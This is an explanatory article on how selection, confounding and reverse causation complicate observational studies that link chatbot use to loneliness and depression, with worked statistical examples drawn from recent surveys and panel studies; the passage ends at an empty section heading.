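# Selection, confounding and reverse causation in observational studies of chatbot users

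## One correlation and the explanations that fit it

Some chatbots, like OpenAI's ChatGPT, will help with almost any task, and others exist mainly to keep the user company. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers have asked whether heavy chatbot use makes people lonelier or more depressed. Much of their evidence is observational, meaning that they record how much people use chatbots and how those people feel, but do not decide who uses what. In these studies, heavy users often feel worse than everyone else. Chatbot use may be the cause, but the same pattern would appear if unhappy people sought chatbots out, if something else (a bereavement, say) led to both the unhappiness and the use, or if the study happened to reach an unrepresentative set of users.

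### A survey of 20,847 Americans

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reported a clear case of the pattern. The study surveyed 20,847 adults who had opted in to an online survey between 20 April and 27 May 2025. Respondents said how often they used AI, on a seven-step scale from never to several times a day, and whether they used it for personal purposes, work or school. The question referred to "artificial intelligence" and did not mention chatbots, but asking about generative AI and language models instead gave nearly the same answers. Just over half of respondents never used AI, and 10.3% used it at least daily.

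The team measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that doctors also use. It has nine items, one for each symptom in the standard American definition of major depression, and people rate how often each symptom has troubled them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Totals run from 0 to 27, and 10 or more counts as at least moderate symptoms, which is a screening result rather than a diagnosis. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* summarises a meta-analysis of 42 studies in which a cutoff of 10 correctly classified 85% of the people whom an interview found depressed and 85% of those whom it did not. In a town where one adult in ten is depressed, the test would flag 22 of every hundred adults, and only eight or nine of those 22 would be depressed.

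Among daily AI users 32.0% scored 10 or more, against 25.9% of the other respondents. The average scores were 7.4 and 6.3.

These raw figures don't separate AI use from everything else that distinguishes daily users, who were younger, richer, better educated, more urban and more often male. So Perlis and colleagues adjusted for those traits. In effect, adjustment compares, for example, a 30-year-old graduate in a city who uses AI every day with similar people who never use it, and averages such comparisons over the sample. A regression model does this in one step, by estimating how scores differ between age groups, income groups and so on, and how much difference remains between users and non-users. Adjustment can only deal with traits that a survey records, and the team pointed out that theirs did not record earlier psychiatric diagnoses.

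After adjustment, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.62). The difference was 0.86 points for people who used it several times a day, so the heaviest users did not score highest, although the two intervals overlap a good deal. The odds of scoring 10 or more were 1.29 times as high with daily use. Odds are the share of people at or above that cutoff divided by the share below it. From a starting share of 25.9%, an odds ratio of 1.29 implies about 31%, so daily users were less than 29% more likely to be depressed.

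A one-point difference is roughly a sixth of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. In *How much change is enough*, Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022) followed 400 British patients and estimated that the smallest drop on the PHQ-9 that patients notice as an improvement is about 1.7 to 2 points. That threshold applies to change within one patient, not to a gap between group averages. An average gap of one point could mean that every user is slightly lower in spirits, or that one user in ten scores ten points higher and the rest are unaffected.

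Personal use was associated with higher scores (by 0.31 points), while work use and school use showed no significant association. Only 707 people were school users, so their null result is weak evidence. Unlike this study, *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no association between overall frequency of use and depressive symptoms after adjustment. Searching for information was associated with fewer symptoms. Using AI for companionship was associated with more, but so were writing assistance and programming, by slightly larger margins.

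Perlis and colleagues wrote that their results fit personal AI use causing depressive symptoms, and were "equally consistent" with depression leading people to use more AI, "or with neither of these". They are right, but readers can easily lose sight of this because the abstract also mentions "modest increases" in symptoms. The team measured each person only once, so the study could not show whether anyone's symptoms increased.

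### What a causal effect would be

One respondent, a woman who uses a chatbot every day, scores 12. If she had spent the same months without it, she might have scored 12 again, or 9, or 15. The causal effect of chatbot use on her is the difference between her actual score and the score she would have had without it. *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook (Hernán and Robins, 2020), calls these two scores potential outcomes. Y(1) is her score with chatbot use and Y(0) is her score without it, so the effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0).

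The trouble is that only one of the two ever happens. As Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, put it, the task is to estimate the missing one from comparisons between groups. The survey compares daily users' scores with those of different people who never use AI, and those people may be a poor guide to what the users would have been like without it. A line of algebra shows where the error gets in. Let A be 1 for users and 0 for non-users, and let E stand for an average. Then

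E[Y | A=1] − E[Y | A=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A=1] + ( E[Y(0) | A=1] − E[Y(0) | A=0] )

On the left is the gap that the survey measures. The first term on the right is the average effect of use on the users. The bracket holds the gap that would have been there anyway, had nobody used a chatbot. (The equation follows from adding and subtracting E[Y(0) | A=1], the average score users would have had without the use.)

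A one-time survey measures only the sum of AI's effect on users and the difference that would have existed without it. Suppose the adjusted gap of 1.08 points is exact. If daily users would have scored 1.08 points higher without AI, it had no effect on them. If they would have scored half a point higher, AI added 0.58 points. If they would have scored two points higher, AI improved their scores by 0.92 points, but they still look worse off than people who never used it. Hernán and Robins give a medical example of such a reversal. Doctors prefer to prescribe aspirin to people at high risk of heart disease, so those who take it can die at 1.5 times the rate of those who don't, even when the drug halves each patient's risk.

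The meaning of "without it" also has to be specified. Hernán and Robins argue that an effect is well defined only if one can say what intervention would produce the change. Losing weight by dieting may affect a person's risk of death differently from losing it by exercise, and "the effect of weight loss" doesn't distinguish between them. "The effect of AI use" has a severe version of this problem. A daily user in the survey might plan meals with ChatGPT or talk to a companion chatbot until two in the morning. Without AI, that person might use a search engine, talk to a friend or have nothing to do that evening.

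### Four small diagrams

Epidemiologists use causal diagrams to sort the possible explanations. In the diagrams described in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004), each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first variable directly affects the second. Leaving out an arrow is a claim that there is no direct effect. The diagram must include every common cause of any two variables in it, even unmeasured ones, and no chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point.

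Apart from chance, two variables can be correlated only if one causes the other, they share a cause, or the analysis holds fixed something they both affect. Chance associations shrink as samples grow, so chance is a poor explanation of the American result, which has more than 20,000 respondents and an interval well above or below zero. Because causation can run in either direction, four causal diagrams remain.

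If chatbot use causes distress, the diagram is *chatbot use → distress*. For instance, hours with a chatbot might replace hours with friends.

The association could also reflect reverse causation, in which distress leads to chatbot use. In *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) use and depressive symptoms*, a commentary on the survey, Lee (2026) considers this at least as plausible as chatbot use causing distress, because a chatbot is always available, nonjudgmental and requires little effort, which would suit someone who is already low or withdrawn. The survey's counts fit this explanation. Of the respondents who scored 10 or more, 12.5% were daily users, against a little under 10% of the rest. To produce that raw difference alone, depression would only have to turn about three more people in every hundred into daily users. Lee adds that distressed people would turn to AI for personal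 matters and not for spreadsheets, which fits the result for personal use. But the association should also appear in personal use if intimate late-night conversations harm people, so this finding does little to decide between the two explanations.

A common cause is a third variable that affects both of the others, as in *chatbot use ← bereavement → distress*. A widow may be sad because her husband has died and talk to a chatbot because the house is quiet, without the sadness or the chatbot use affecting the other. Bereavement is then a confounder, and the distortion it introduces into the comparison is called confounding. Bashir and colleagues give the example that people with more bookshelves have less gum disease. Money and education lead to both more books and more access to dentists, so adding bookshelves would not improve anyone's gums. Perlis and colleagues tested one possible confounder.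 They suspected that AI use might stand in for time online, but it had no correlation with social media use, and adding social media to the model did not change the main result. Social isolation, another possible confounder, remains untested. The psychologist David Ellis suggested it in *expert reaction to study on the association between Generative AI use*, a set of comments for journalists from the Science Media Centre.

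The last diagram is *chatbot use → being in the data ← distress*. Its middle variable is a collider, meaning it has two causes, and a study that looks only at people in the data holds it fixed. If a researcher recruits from an online forum that attracts both heavy chatbot users and people in distress, a member who hardly uses chatbots is probably there because of distress. Among members, light use and distress therefore go together, even if the two are unrelated in the wider population. This simple version makes heavy users look *better* off. To produce the pattern in the American survey, selection would have to depend on the combination of use and distress. For example, contented heavy users might be too busy to answer surveys, while contented non-users still answer them.

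The correlation could also come from how people report their use. In the same set of comments, the psychologist Chris Ferguson objected that depressed people overestimate their use of technology. If so, distress changes their questionnaire answers, and their actual use may be no different. Hernán and colleagues class such errors with reverse causation because the outcome (here, distress) affects the measured exposure (here, reported use). Ferguson concluded that there was very little reason to think the correlations were real. His argument supports that conclusion only if depressed people overstate their AI use in particular, and by enough to explain the correlations. Ferguson offered no figures on this.

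### Two meanings of "selection"

Researchers say "selection" both when they mean that unhappy people are more likely to take up chatbots and when they mean that unhappy users are more likely to end up in a study. These are different problems. Hernán and Robins note that statisticians and economists often use "selection bias" for both, while they themselves keep the term for the second and call the first confounding. (Some authors mean a third thing by it. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* records an older use in descriptive work, for any sample that fails to represent the population.)

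"Selection" can mean selection into use or selection into the sample, so it is safer to specify which. Selection into use means that people who start or increase their chatbot use already differed from those who did not, either because distress led them to use chatbots or because something else caused both the distress and the use. Selection into the sample means that whether someone appears in the data depends on their use, their distress, or the causes of either.

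A perfect census of every adult in the country would eliminate selection into the sample but leave selection into use exactly as bad as before. Weighting a sample to match census figures, as Perlis and colleagues did for age, gender, education, race and region, is an attempt to correct selection into the sample and does not address selection into use.

Randomised experiments remove selection into use, because people are assigned to use the chatbot by chance, regardless of how unhappy they were beforehand. But randomisation doesn't stop the sample from becoming skewed if the people whom the chatbot upsets drop out before the final questionnaire.

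Confounding and selection bias are easily mistaken for each other. Hernán and colleagues point out that "healthy worker bias", an old term from occupational medicine, is used for both. Comparing factory workers with the general public is misleading because good health is a common cause of being hired and staying alive, which is confounding. Studying a chemical only in workers who are still in their jobs is misleading because the chemical may have made the sickest leave, which is selection into the sample. Researchers studying companion chatbots could make the first error by comparing subscribers with the public, and the second by surveying only subscribers who have not yet cancelled.

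### A population in which chatbots do nothing

Selection into use can by itself produce a gap in loneliness between heavy chatbot users and other people. In an invented population of 10,000 people, 2,000 are lonely, and chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Lonely people like chatbots more, so 30% of them become heavy users, compared with 10% of the others. Of the 1,400 heavy users, 600 are therefore lonely.

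| | Heavy users | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Not lonely | 800 | 7,200 | 8,000 |
| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |
| Share lonely | 43% | 16% | 20% |

A survey of this population would find that 43% of heavy users are lonely, compared with 16% of everyone else. The odds ratio is nearly 3.9, much higher than the 1.29 in the American data. But the same 2,000 people would still be lonely if every chatbot were switched off. In the equation above, the effect on users is therefore zero, and the term in brackets accounts for the whole gap of 27 percentage points.

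Confounding can produce the same table. Suppose that the 2,000 are recently bereaved, that bereavement has made all of them lonely, that nobody else is lonely, and that grief rather than loneliness leads 30% of them to use chatbots. Every count would be the same, so no analysis of these four numbers could distinguish between the two explanations. A larger survey would only estimate the same numbers more precisely.

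If chatbots comfort people and 100 of the 600 lonely heavy users stop being lonely, the share of lonely people among heavy users falls to 36%. That is still more than twice the 16% among everyone else, so the chatbots would look harmful in a survey even though they helped. If chatbots instead do harm and 100 of the 800 heavy users who were not lonely become lonely, the share rises to 50%. Selection is just as strong in this case, but the chatbots have also made 100 people lonely.

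More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Distress in March may lead to chatbot use in April, which may lead to more distress in May. A causal diagram can't contain cycles, but it can show this loop if each month gets its own point. A bereavement in February may have started the whole sequence, and the survey may miss the worst cases because those people don't answer surveys. Hernán and Robins note that knowing the order of events rules out only an effect of the later event on the earlier one, so a shared cause or selection into the sample could still explain the correlation.

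Proof of selection into use therefore does not show that use is harmless. A researcher who proved that lonely people take up chatbots three times as often as others would have explained much of the gap in the invented population, but would still not know whether those 100 people exist. Finding out takes other kinds of study, and their results so far are mixed. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) found no significant link between frequent AI use and later depression scores. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT users randomly assigned to two weeks without AI assistants became slightly less lonely than those who gave them up for a day.

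## Reverse causation: when distress leads to chatbot use

In reverse causation, the outcome leads to the exposure. Here, that would mean people use chatbots because they are lonely or depressed. Reverse causation is easy to confuse with confounding and with a feedback loop, in which loneliness and chatbot use each increase the other. The differences are clearer if one imagines a student who has moved to a new city, is lonely there and talks to a chatbot every evening, and then changes one part of the student's situation at a time.

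| Explanation | If he made friends and stopped being lonely | If he lost the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Use causes loneliness | He would use it as much as before | He would be less lonely |
| Reverse causation | He would use it less | He would be as lonely as before |
| Confounding | He would use it as much as before | He would be as lonely as before |
| Feedback loop | He would use it less | He would be less lonely |

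In the confounding row, the move took him away from his friends and, independently, gave him many questions about bus routes and tenancy forms.

Someone deciding whether to restrict chatbots needs only the last column, which is the same for reverse causation and confounding. Researchers need the distinction because it determines what they have to measure. A confounder could be almost anything, whereas reverse causation starts from earlier loneliness, which a survey can ask about. If loneliness in March leads to chatbot use in April and also lasts into May, it is a common cause of the use in April and the loneliness in May. Reverse causation therefore becomes a form of confounding once the variables have dates, and researchers who recorded loneliness in March can adjust for it.

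Feedback between loneliness and chatbot use does not necessarily escalate. If an extra point of loneliness adds 0.3 points of use a month later, and each point of use adds 0.2 points of loneliness a month after that, the original point leads to another 0.06 points of loneliness, and the next round adds almost nothing. If chatbots comfort people, the feedback can also reduce loneliness, because loneliness raises use and use then lowers loneliness.

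### Compensation and displacement

Researchers who expect loneliness to come before chatbot use usually cite the social compensation hypothesis, while those who expect use to come first cite the social displacement hypothesis. Hu (2026) describes both hypotheses, which are older than today's chatbots, in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*. According to the compensation hypothesis, people who have few friends, or who find it hard to meet them, look for company online instead, and Lee pointed out that a chatbot is always available.

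According to the displacement hypothesis, time with a machine replaces time with people. The psychologist Robert Kraut and others raised this worry about the internet in 1998. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which Kraut co-wrote, applies it to chatbots.

The compensation and displacement hypotheses predict different sequences. Under compensation, people lose company or start to feel lonely, and then use chatbots more. Under displacement, they use chatbots more, spend less time with other people, and then become lonelier. Time with people should fall quickly, since time spent on a chatbot is taken from that same day, but friendships might take months to weaken. Both sequences can happen to the same person, forming a feedback loop.

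The compensation hypothesis also includes the claim that chatbots help lonely people feel better, so evidence that lonely people seek them out supports only half of it. A lonely person may turn to a chatbot and feel no different. A rival idea, social enhancement, predicts that people who already have plenty of friends gain the most from online company.

Asking users directly whether chatbots have displaced offline contact does not establish which came first, the chatbot use or the loss of contact. Xiao (2026), in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, surveyed 843 users of companion chatbots once and measured how far they attributed a loss of offline contact to the chatbots. This measure relies on users' own judgments of cause, and although they know a good deal about how they spend their time, they cannot observe how they would have spent it without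 the app.

### The two-wave model

To find out what came first, researchers can survey the same people twice. The usual analysis is the cross-lagged panel model. Let U be chatbot use, D be distress, and 1 and 2 be the two survey waves. The model consists of two regressions:

U2 = a·U1 + b·D1 + error

D2 = c·D1 + d·U1 + error

The coefficients a and c measure how much people's chatbot use and distress persist from one wave to the next. The cross-lagged coefficients, b and d, are of more interest here. A positive b means that, among people who used chatbots equally at the first wave, the more distressed ones used them more at the second, as reverse causation predicts. A positive d means that, among people who were equally distressed at the first wave, the heavier users were more distressed at the second, as we would expect if use increases distress. Researchers normally express all four coefficients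 in standard deviations, so that b and d are on the same scale.

*AI Technology panic*, by Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), is an early application to AI and the best known. The team surveyed Chinese schoolchildren on paper in the spring and autumn terms of 2022 and analysed data from 3,843 pupils, whose average age was 13. The pupils filled in the PHQ-9 for depression, a seven-item anxiety scale, and five items about AI dependence adapted from smartphone addiction scales. One of the five was about trying and failing to cut down. By the team's cutoff, 17% of pupils were dependent in spring and 24% in autumn.

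Depression in spring predicted AI dependence in autumn (coefficient 0.104), as did anxiety (0.078). Dependence in spring predicted neither depression nor anxiety in autumn (0.018 for both). For depression, the p-value of 0.188 implies a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.045, so this null result is fairly precise and doesn't just reflect a small sample.

The team also found that more depressed pupils later reported stronger motives to use AI for escape and to avoid being alone, and slightly weaker motives to use it for entertainment and finding information. Pupils with strong escape or social motives in spring were more dependent on AI in autumn. This looks a lot like compensation, but the estimated paths from depression to dependence were tiny (0.008 through escape motives and 0.005 through social motives).

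Huang and colleagues concluded that panic about AI dependence was unnecessary for now. That seems fair for 2022, but the result is weak evidence about today's chatbots. The questionnaire's definition of AI included voice assistants such as Siri and service robots. The published wording also lists ChatGPT, which Perlis and colleagues date to late 2022, after the first wave. Almost none of these pupils can have been confiding in a modern language model. Huang and colleagues also suggested that AI could help relieve adolescents' emotional problems, but the panel doesn't show this. If dependence on AI relieved depression, d should be negative, and it was close to zero.

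### Why "earlier predicts later" is weaker than it sounds

Lasting differences between people can make b and d both positive even when distress and use have no effect on each other, so positive values alone don't show that either affects the other.

Suppose that some children have miserable home lives, which make them persistently more depressed and more attached to their devices. Each child's depression and AI use also vary randomly around their lasting levels, so a single questionnaire measures the lasting level plus a temporary variation. Adjusting for a child's AI use in spring therefore removes only part of that child's lasting tendency to use AI. The spring depression score partly reflects the child's home life, so it helps predict AI use in autumn even though changes in depression have no effect on AI use.

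The size of this illusion is easy to work out. Let r be the correlation between distress and use, which in this example is the same within a wave as across waves. Let sU and sD be the correlations of use and distress with themselves from one wave to the next. The two regressions then give

b = r(1 − sU) / (1 − r²)

d = r(1 − sD) / (1 − r²)

With r = 0.2, sU = 0.4 and sD = 0.7, b is 0.125 and d is 0.06. Distress seems to affect use twice as strongly as use affects distress, even though neither affects the other in this example. The estimates differ only because use is less stable than distress.

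Lasting differences between people could easily produce the 0.104 in the Chinese result. The 0.018 in the other direction is harder to explain this way, because if AI dependence correlated at 0.4 between the waves, depression would have to correlate at about 0.9, which is implausible for 13-year-olds measured half a year apart. But the 0.018 is uncertain, and at the top of its interval a depression correlation of about 0.74 would be enough. The panel results therefore point towards reverse causation but don't establish it. Researchers need at least three waves and a different model to separate lasting differences from changes within a person.

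Measurement error adds to the problem, because scores on a noisy scale correlate less strongly from one wave to the next, which lowers the scale's s in the formulas. If researchers measure distress badly, they can't fully adjust for earlier distress, and some of its effect is attributed to chatbot use, which then looks harmful. Measuring use badly makes distress look like a stronger cause of use than it is. In the Chinese panel the scales were about equally consistent (0.88 for dependence and 0.90 for depression in spring, where 1 is perfect agreement among the items), so unequal error is probably not the main worry there. It would be a worry in a study that compared, for example, a single question about loneliness with a long scale of chatbot use.

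The time between survey waves also influences which effects a study can detect. An effect of 0.3 that halves every month shrinks to less than 0.005 after six months, and a survey at that point would miss it. Huang and colleagues suggest that AI dependence might affect mental health for only a few days. A six-month study would also miss harm that appears only after years of neglected friendships. If distress gradually leads to a lasting chatbot habit, while a bad night with a chatbot worsens mood only for the next day, a survey every six months would detect only reverse causation even though the influence may run both ways.

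### Newer panels of students

Later studies have not repeated the Chinese panel on the same scale with modern chatbots. The closest is *AI Empowerment or Hidden Concern?* (Hou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which followed 221 students at a university in Henan for six months. More anxious students later reported stronger motives to use AI for escape and for company, and more depressed students reported stronger escape motives. Motives did not significantly predict later mental health. The direction matches the result in schoolchildren, but a sample of 221 would often miss a coefficient of 0.1, so the lack of a significant effect on mental health is much weaker evidence here. The study also measured students' motives for using AI, which can change while their hours of use stay the same.

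Hu found more mixed results after surveying 1,200 vocational college students three times, about eight weeks apart. The exposure was how supported students felt by AI chat tools, measured with items such as "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for". Feeling supported at the second wave predicted less loneliness at the third (coefficient −0.166), but the same association between the first and second waves was not significant (−0.043). In both intervals, students who felt more supported by AI went on to have more anxiety about social interaction, and socially anxious students went on to become lonelier. If these associations were causal, feeling supported by chatbots would reduce loneliness directly but also increase it indirectly, by raising social anxiety.

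There are good reasons not to take these results as causal. Hu notes that socially anxious students may be more inclined to seek AI support or to perceive it, and that this kind of model can't strictly separate lasting differences between students from changes within them. A model meant to separate the two did not reach a stable solution. The depression data also look odd. Average PHQ-9 scores were almost the same at the second and third waves (12.39 and 12.45), with a similar spread, yet the share of students scoring 10 or more rose from 55.0% to 72.9%.

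Taken at face value, though, Hu's data fit poorly with the second half of the compensation hypothesis. Feeling supported by AI predicted less loneliness among students who had plenty of support from family and friends (coefficient −0.287), but not among those who had little (−0.023, indistinguishable from zero). Social enhancement would predict this pattern, which suggests that lonely people may look to chatbots for company without being the ones who benefit.

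Some studies measure different variables months apart but measure each only once, so they lack the advantages of a panel. Liu, Gu and Shi (2026), in *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress*, asked 865 Chinese undergraduates about AI dependence in November 2025 and about distress the following May. The more dependent students were more distressed, with a coefficient of 0.284. But the team did not measure distress in November, so students who were already distressed then and relied on AI because of it could account for the whole association.

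*Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* (2026), by the same three researchers, found nearly the opposite. Among 1,451 students, AI dependence in January had no significant direct association with anxiety in June. More dependent students were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, which was in turn associated with slightly lower anxiety. This study also had no earlier measure of anxiety, so its reassuring result deserves no more trust than an alarming one would.

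Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, reviewed research on adolescents and judged that symptoms precede AI use more consistently than AI use precedes symptoms. The longitudinal evidence they cite for this comes only from the 2022 panel of Chinese schoolchildren. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, graded 22 empirical studies of how people engage with conversational AI by how much could be learned from them about causal direction. Sixteen received the lower grade, six a moderate one and none a high one.

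### A year on Character.AI

The students in these panels mostly used general-purpose tools. Zhang and colleagues studied people for whom company is a more likely motive: American users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors and characters that they have made up themselves. The team surveyed 1,182 users between September 2024 and September 2025 and reached 439 of them again after about 12 months. (Losing 63% of a sample is a serious problem in its own right.)

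The team measured engagement by how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how readily they confided in them. The intensity scale covered daily minutes of use and feelings, such as whether users would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared. Well-being was the average of six items, including life satisfaction, loneliness and a sense of belonging.

If X is engagement and W is well-being, their main model, leaving out the control variables, is

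X2 = a·X1 + error

W2 = r·W1 + b·X2 + c·X1 + error

The letters a, b and c have new meanings here. This model differs from the cross-lagged model in two ways. It uses later engagement, X2, to help predict well-being at the same survey. Its first equation also leaves out earlier well-being, so the model doesn't test whether unhappy users later became heavier users. Folk and Dunn (2026) did test both directions over 12 months, in *How does turning to AI for companionship predict loneliness and vice versa?*, and found some evidence for each.

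Baseline engagement had no significant direct association with well-being a year later. For intensity, c was −0.03 (interval −0.13 to 0.06), and the results for companionship and confiding were similar. The team did find an indirect path. People who used chatbots intensively at baseline tended to still do so a year later (a = 0.42), and those who were using them intensively at that point had lower well-being than their baseline scores would predict (b = −0.08). Multiplying a and b gives an indirect association of −0.03.

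The total lagged association, c + ab, is the sum of the direct and indirect parts. It is this study's closest equivalent to the cross-lagged coefficient of use on later distress. For intensity, it is about −0.06. If one of two equally contented users used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively, the model predicts a gap between them of about 0.06 standard deviations a year later.

Half of that small number depends on b, and b could reflect causation in either direction. Someone who lost a job or a partner during the year would report lower well-being at follow-up and might also have turned to Character.AI more. Adjusting for baseline well-being doesn't help, because the loss came afterwards. The reverse effect wouldn't have to be large. If engagement had no influence on well-being, but people who ended up one standard deviation less happy than expected raised their intensity by about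 0.15 standard deviations, the same regression would return a b of −0.08, given how much of each variable the model leaves unexplained.

Zhang and colleagues were aware that measuring engagement and well-being together is a weakness, and their reply was a simulation. They constructed an imaginary measure of engagement at some point during the year, as a weighted average of the baseline and follow-up scores:

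X(mid-year) = w·X1 + (1 − w)·X2 + noise

They varied w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, tried four amounts of noise, and used each simulated score in place of the follow-up score. The association with later well-being stayed negative throughout, but it grew weaker as the weight shifted towards baseline, and noise weakened it further.

This shows that the negative sign does not depend on using the follow-up score alone, but it is much weaker evidence about the direction of causation. Any simulated score with w below 1 contains some of the follow-up score, so its association with chatbot use can include any effect of a bad year on that use. The score comes entirely from before the year began only when w = 1 and there is no noise, and the association is weakest there. One would expect this if much of b were reverse causation, but also if chatbots do harm quickly and last year's use no longer matters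 much, so the simulation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The team's test of displacement has the same difficulty. People who used chatbots more intensively at follow-up spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying the two gives about −0.02, which leaves −0.06 of the association between intensity and well-being unaccounted for by in-person time. On these figures, lower in-person interaction accounts for less than a third of the association, although the paper's abstract describes the links with well-being as "mainly explained" by it. The remainder was no longer statistically significant, but it was still larger than the part accounted for by in-person interaction.

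The follow-up survey was also the first to ask about time with other people, so the data can't show whether anyone started spending less time with others. In the deactivation experiment by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, people who gave up AI assistants socialised more, which is better evidence that AI use displaces time with people. On Character.AI, people may have turned to chatbots because their evenings were already empty.

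## Confounding: what heavy users have in common besides their use

A man whose friends have all moved away may be lonely and talk to Character.AI every evening because nobody else is around. Another man may see less of his friends because he prefers the chatbot, and grow lonely as a result. A single survey would record heavy use, few friends and a high loneliness score for both men. In the first case, the lack of friends is a confounder, because it causes both the use and the loneliness. In the second, it is a mediator, a step through which use leads to loneliness.

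### When adjustment helps and when it misleads

If a lack of friends is a confounder, adjusting for the number of friends removes a difference that chatbots did not cause. If it is a mediator, the same adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure, a problem epidemiologists call over-adjustment. For example, suppose chatbots make people lonely only by reducing how many friends they have. Users and non-users with the same number of friends will then be equally lonely, and the adjusted analysis will show no harm.

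Adjusting for a collider can create an association between unrelated variables. Suppose that hours of chatbot use are unrelated to loneliness, but that both raise people's scores on a scale of problematic use, each with a correlation of 0.3. Among people with the same score, those who use chatbots less will tend to be lonelier, because something other than use must have raised their scores. If researchers adjust for the scale, an extra standard deviation of use will be associated with about 0.1 standard deviations less loneliness, which will make chatbots look mildly helpful.

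Timing settles many of these cases, because use cannot change anything that happened before it began. Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, recommend adjusting for traits that came before the exposure and affect the exposure, the outcome or both, except those that affect only the exposure, such as a free chatbot subscription from a phone company. Adjusting for the subscription would remove a harmless source of differences in use, so hidden confounders would account for more of the differences that remain. When a confounder is missing from the data, they recommend adjusting for a stand-in. An old antidepressant prescription, for example, could stand in for a history of depression.

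When a survey asks everything on one day, researchers can't tell from the timing whether a variable influenced chatbot use or resulted from it. Inoue and colleagues call this the confounder-mediator dilemma, and one remedy they mention is to report the results both with and without adjusting for that variable.

*Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Users who had longer sessions were slightly lonelier (correlation 0.101), but those who used the chatbots more often were not significantly lonelier. In a regression that also included neuroticism, agreeableness, social network size, problematic use and several other variables, the coefficient on session length was 0.060 and no longer significant.

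Neuroticism, a lasting tendency to worry and low mood, is a reasonable confounder. Network size could be a confounder or a mediator. The team itself describes problematic use as a mediator, so the adjusted estimate of 0.060 leaves out one way they think long sessions may make people lonelier. Their summary that usage "does not directly predict loneliness" is accurate as long as readers notice the word "directly". The p-value implies an interval from about −0.02 to 0.14, which includes the original 0.101, so the survey was too small to show whether adjustment changed anything.

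### The size of the error

Some algebra gives the error that results from leaving out a confounder. Let Y be the outcome, let A be 1 for users and 0 for non-users, let C be the confounder, and suppose that

Y = β·A + γ·C + error

Here β is the causal effect of use, and γ is the effect of the confounder on the outcome. On average, a researcher who leaves out C will get

β + γ·δ

where δ is the average difference in C between users and non-users. The extra term, γδ, is the omitted-variable bias.

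Suppose an earlier episode of depression adds 5 points to a person's PHQ-9 score today, and that 30% of daily AI users have had one, compared with 20% of otherwise similar people who never use AI. The bias is 5 × 0.10, or 0.5 points, which is nearly half of the 1.08-point gap in the American survey. To produce the whole gap, the two shares would have to differ by about 22 percentage points. That would be a large difference for one confounder, but the biases from separate confounders add up.

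A trait biases the comparison only if it affects mood and is more common in either users or non-users. If a trait that worsens mood is less common among users, or one that improves mood is more common among them, the bias is negative and can hide a harm caused by chatbot use.

When researchers adjust for a mediator, the coefficient on use also falls by γδ, but here γδ is the part of the effect of use that runs through the mediator. A drop in the coefficient after adjustment therefore doesn't prove that there was confounding.

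### Likely confounders, and which way they push

Higher incomes probably made the American daily users look less depressed than they otherwise would have. Among them, 34.2% had household incomes of at least $100,000, compared with 18.3% of the other respondents, and 21.4% had a graduate degree, compared with 10.5%. Richer people tend to have fewer depressive symptoms. If people with high incomes scored 2 points lower on the PHQ-9, the income difference would lower daily users' average score by about 0.3 points relative to the other respondents'. Perlis and colleagues adjusted for income and education, but only in broad brackets, and not for savings or job security, so some of this bias may remain.

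Age biases the comparison in the opposite direction, making daily users look worse. Only 7.2% of them were 65 or over, compared with 21.6% of the rest, and older Americans tend to report fewer symptoms. In the raw counts, the odds of scoring 10 or more were about 1.35 times as high for daily users, and adjusting for all the recorded traits reduced this ratio only to 1.29. The small change may mean that these traits caused little confounding, or that their effects nearly cancelled out.

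Losing a job can cause depression. It also gives a person more free time, so it would tend to increase personal chatbot use while ending use at work. Perlis and colleagues did not adjust for employment, so differences in employment could help explain why personal use was associated with higher depression scores and work use was not.

Earlier psychiatric illness is the most obvious possible confounder. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of about 1,800 American adults, people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for mental health support. People who had ever seen a counsellor were also more likely to do so, and for many of them the counselling probably came first. But these figures surely overstate how well illness predicts AI use in general, since people without mental health concerns have little reason to discuss them with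 a chatbot.

A confounder may also distort one comparison and not another. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* reports on 952 people who filled in a screening questionnaire for psychosis risk. The average distress score was almost the same for people who had ever used generative AI (13.9) as for those who never had (13.1). But among users, those who used it several times a day averaged 21.8, and the rest averaged 12.7. If the risk came before the use, it would badly distort a comparison of heavy and light users but barely affect a comparison of users and non-users.

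### Older adults in Guangzhou

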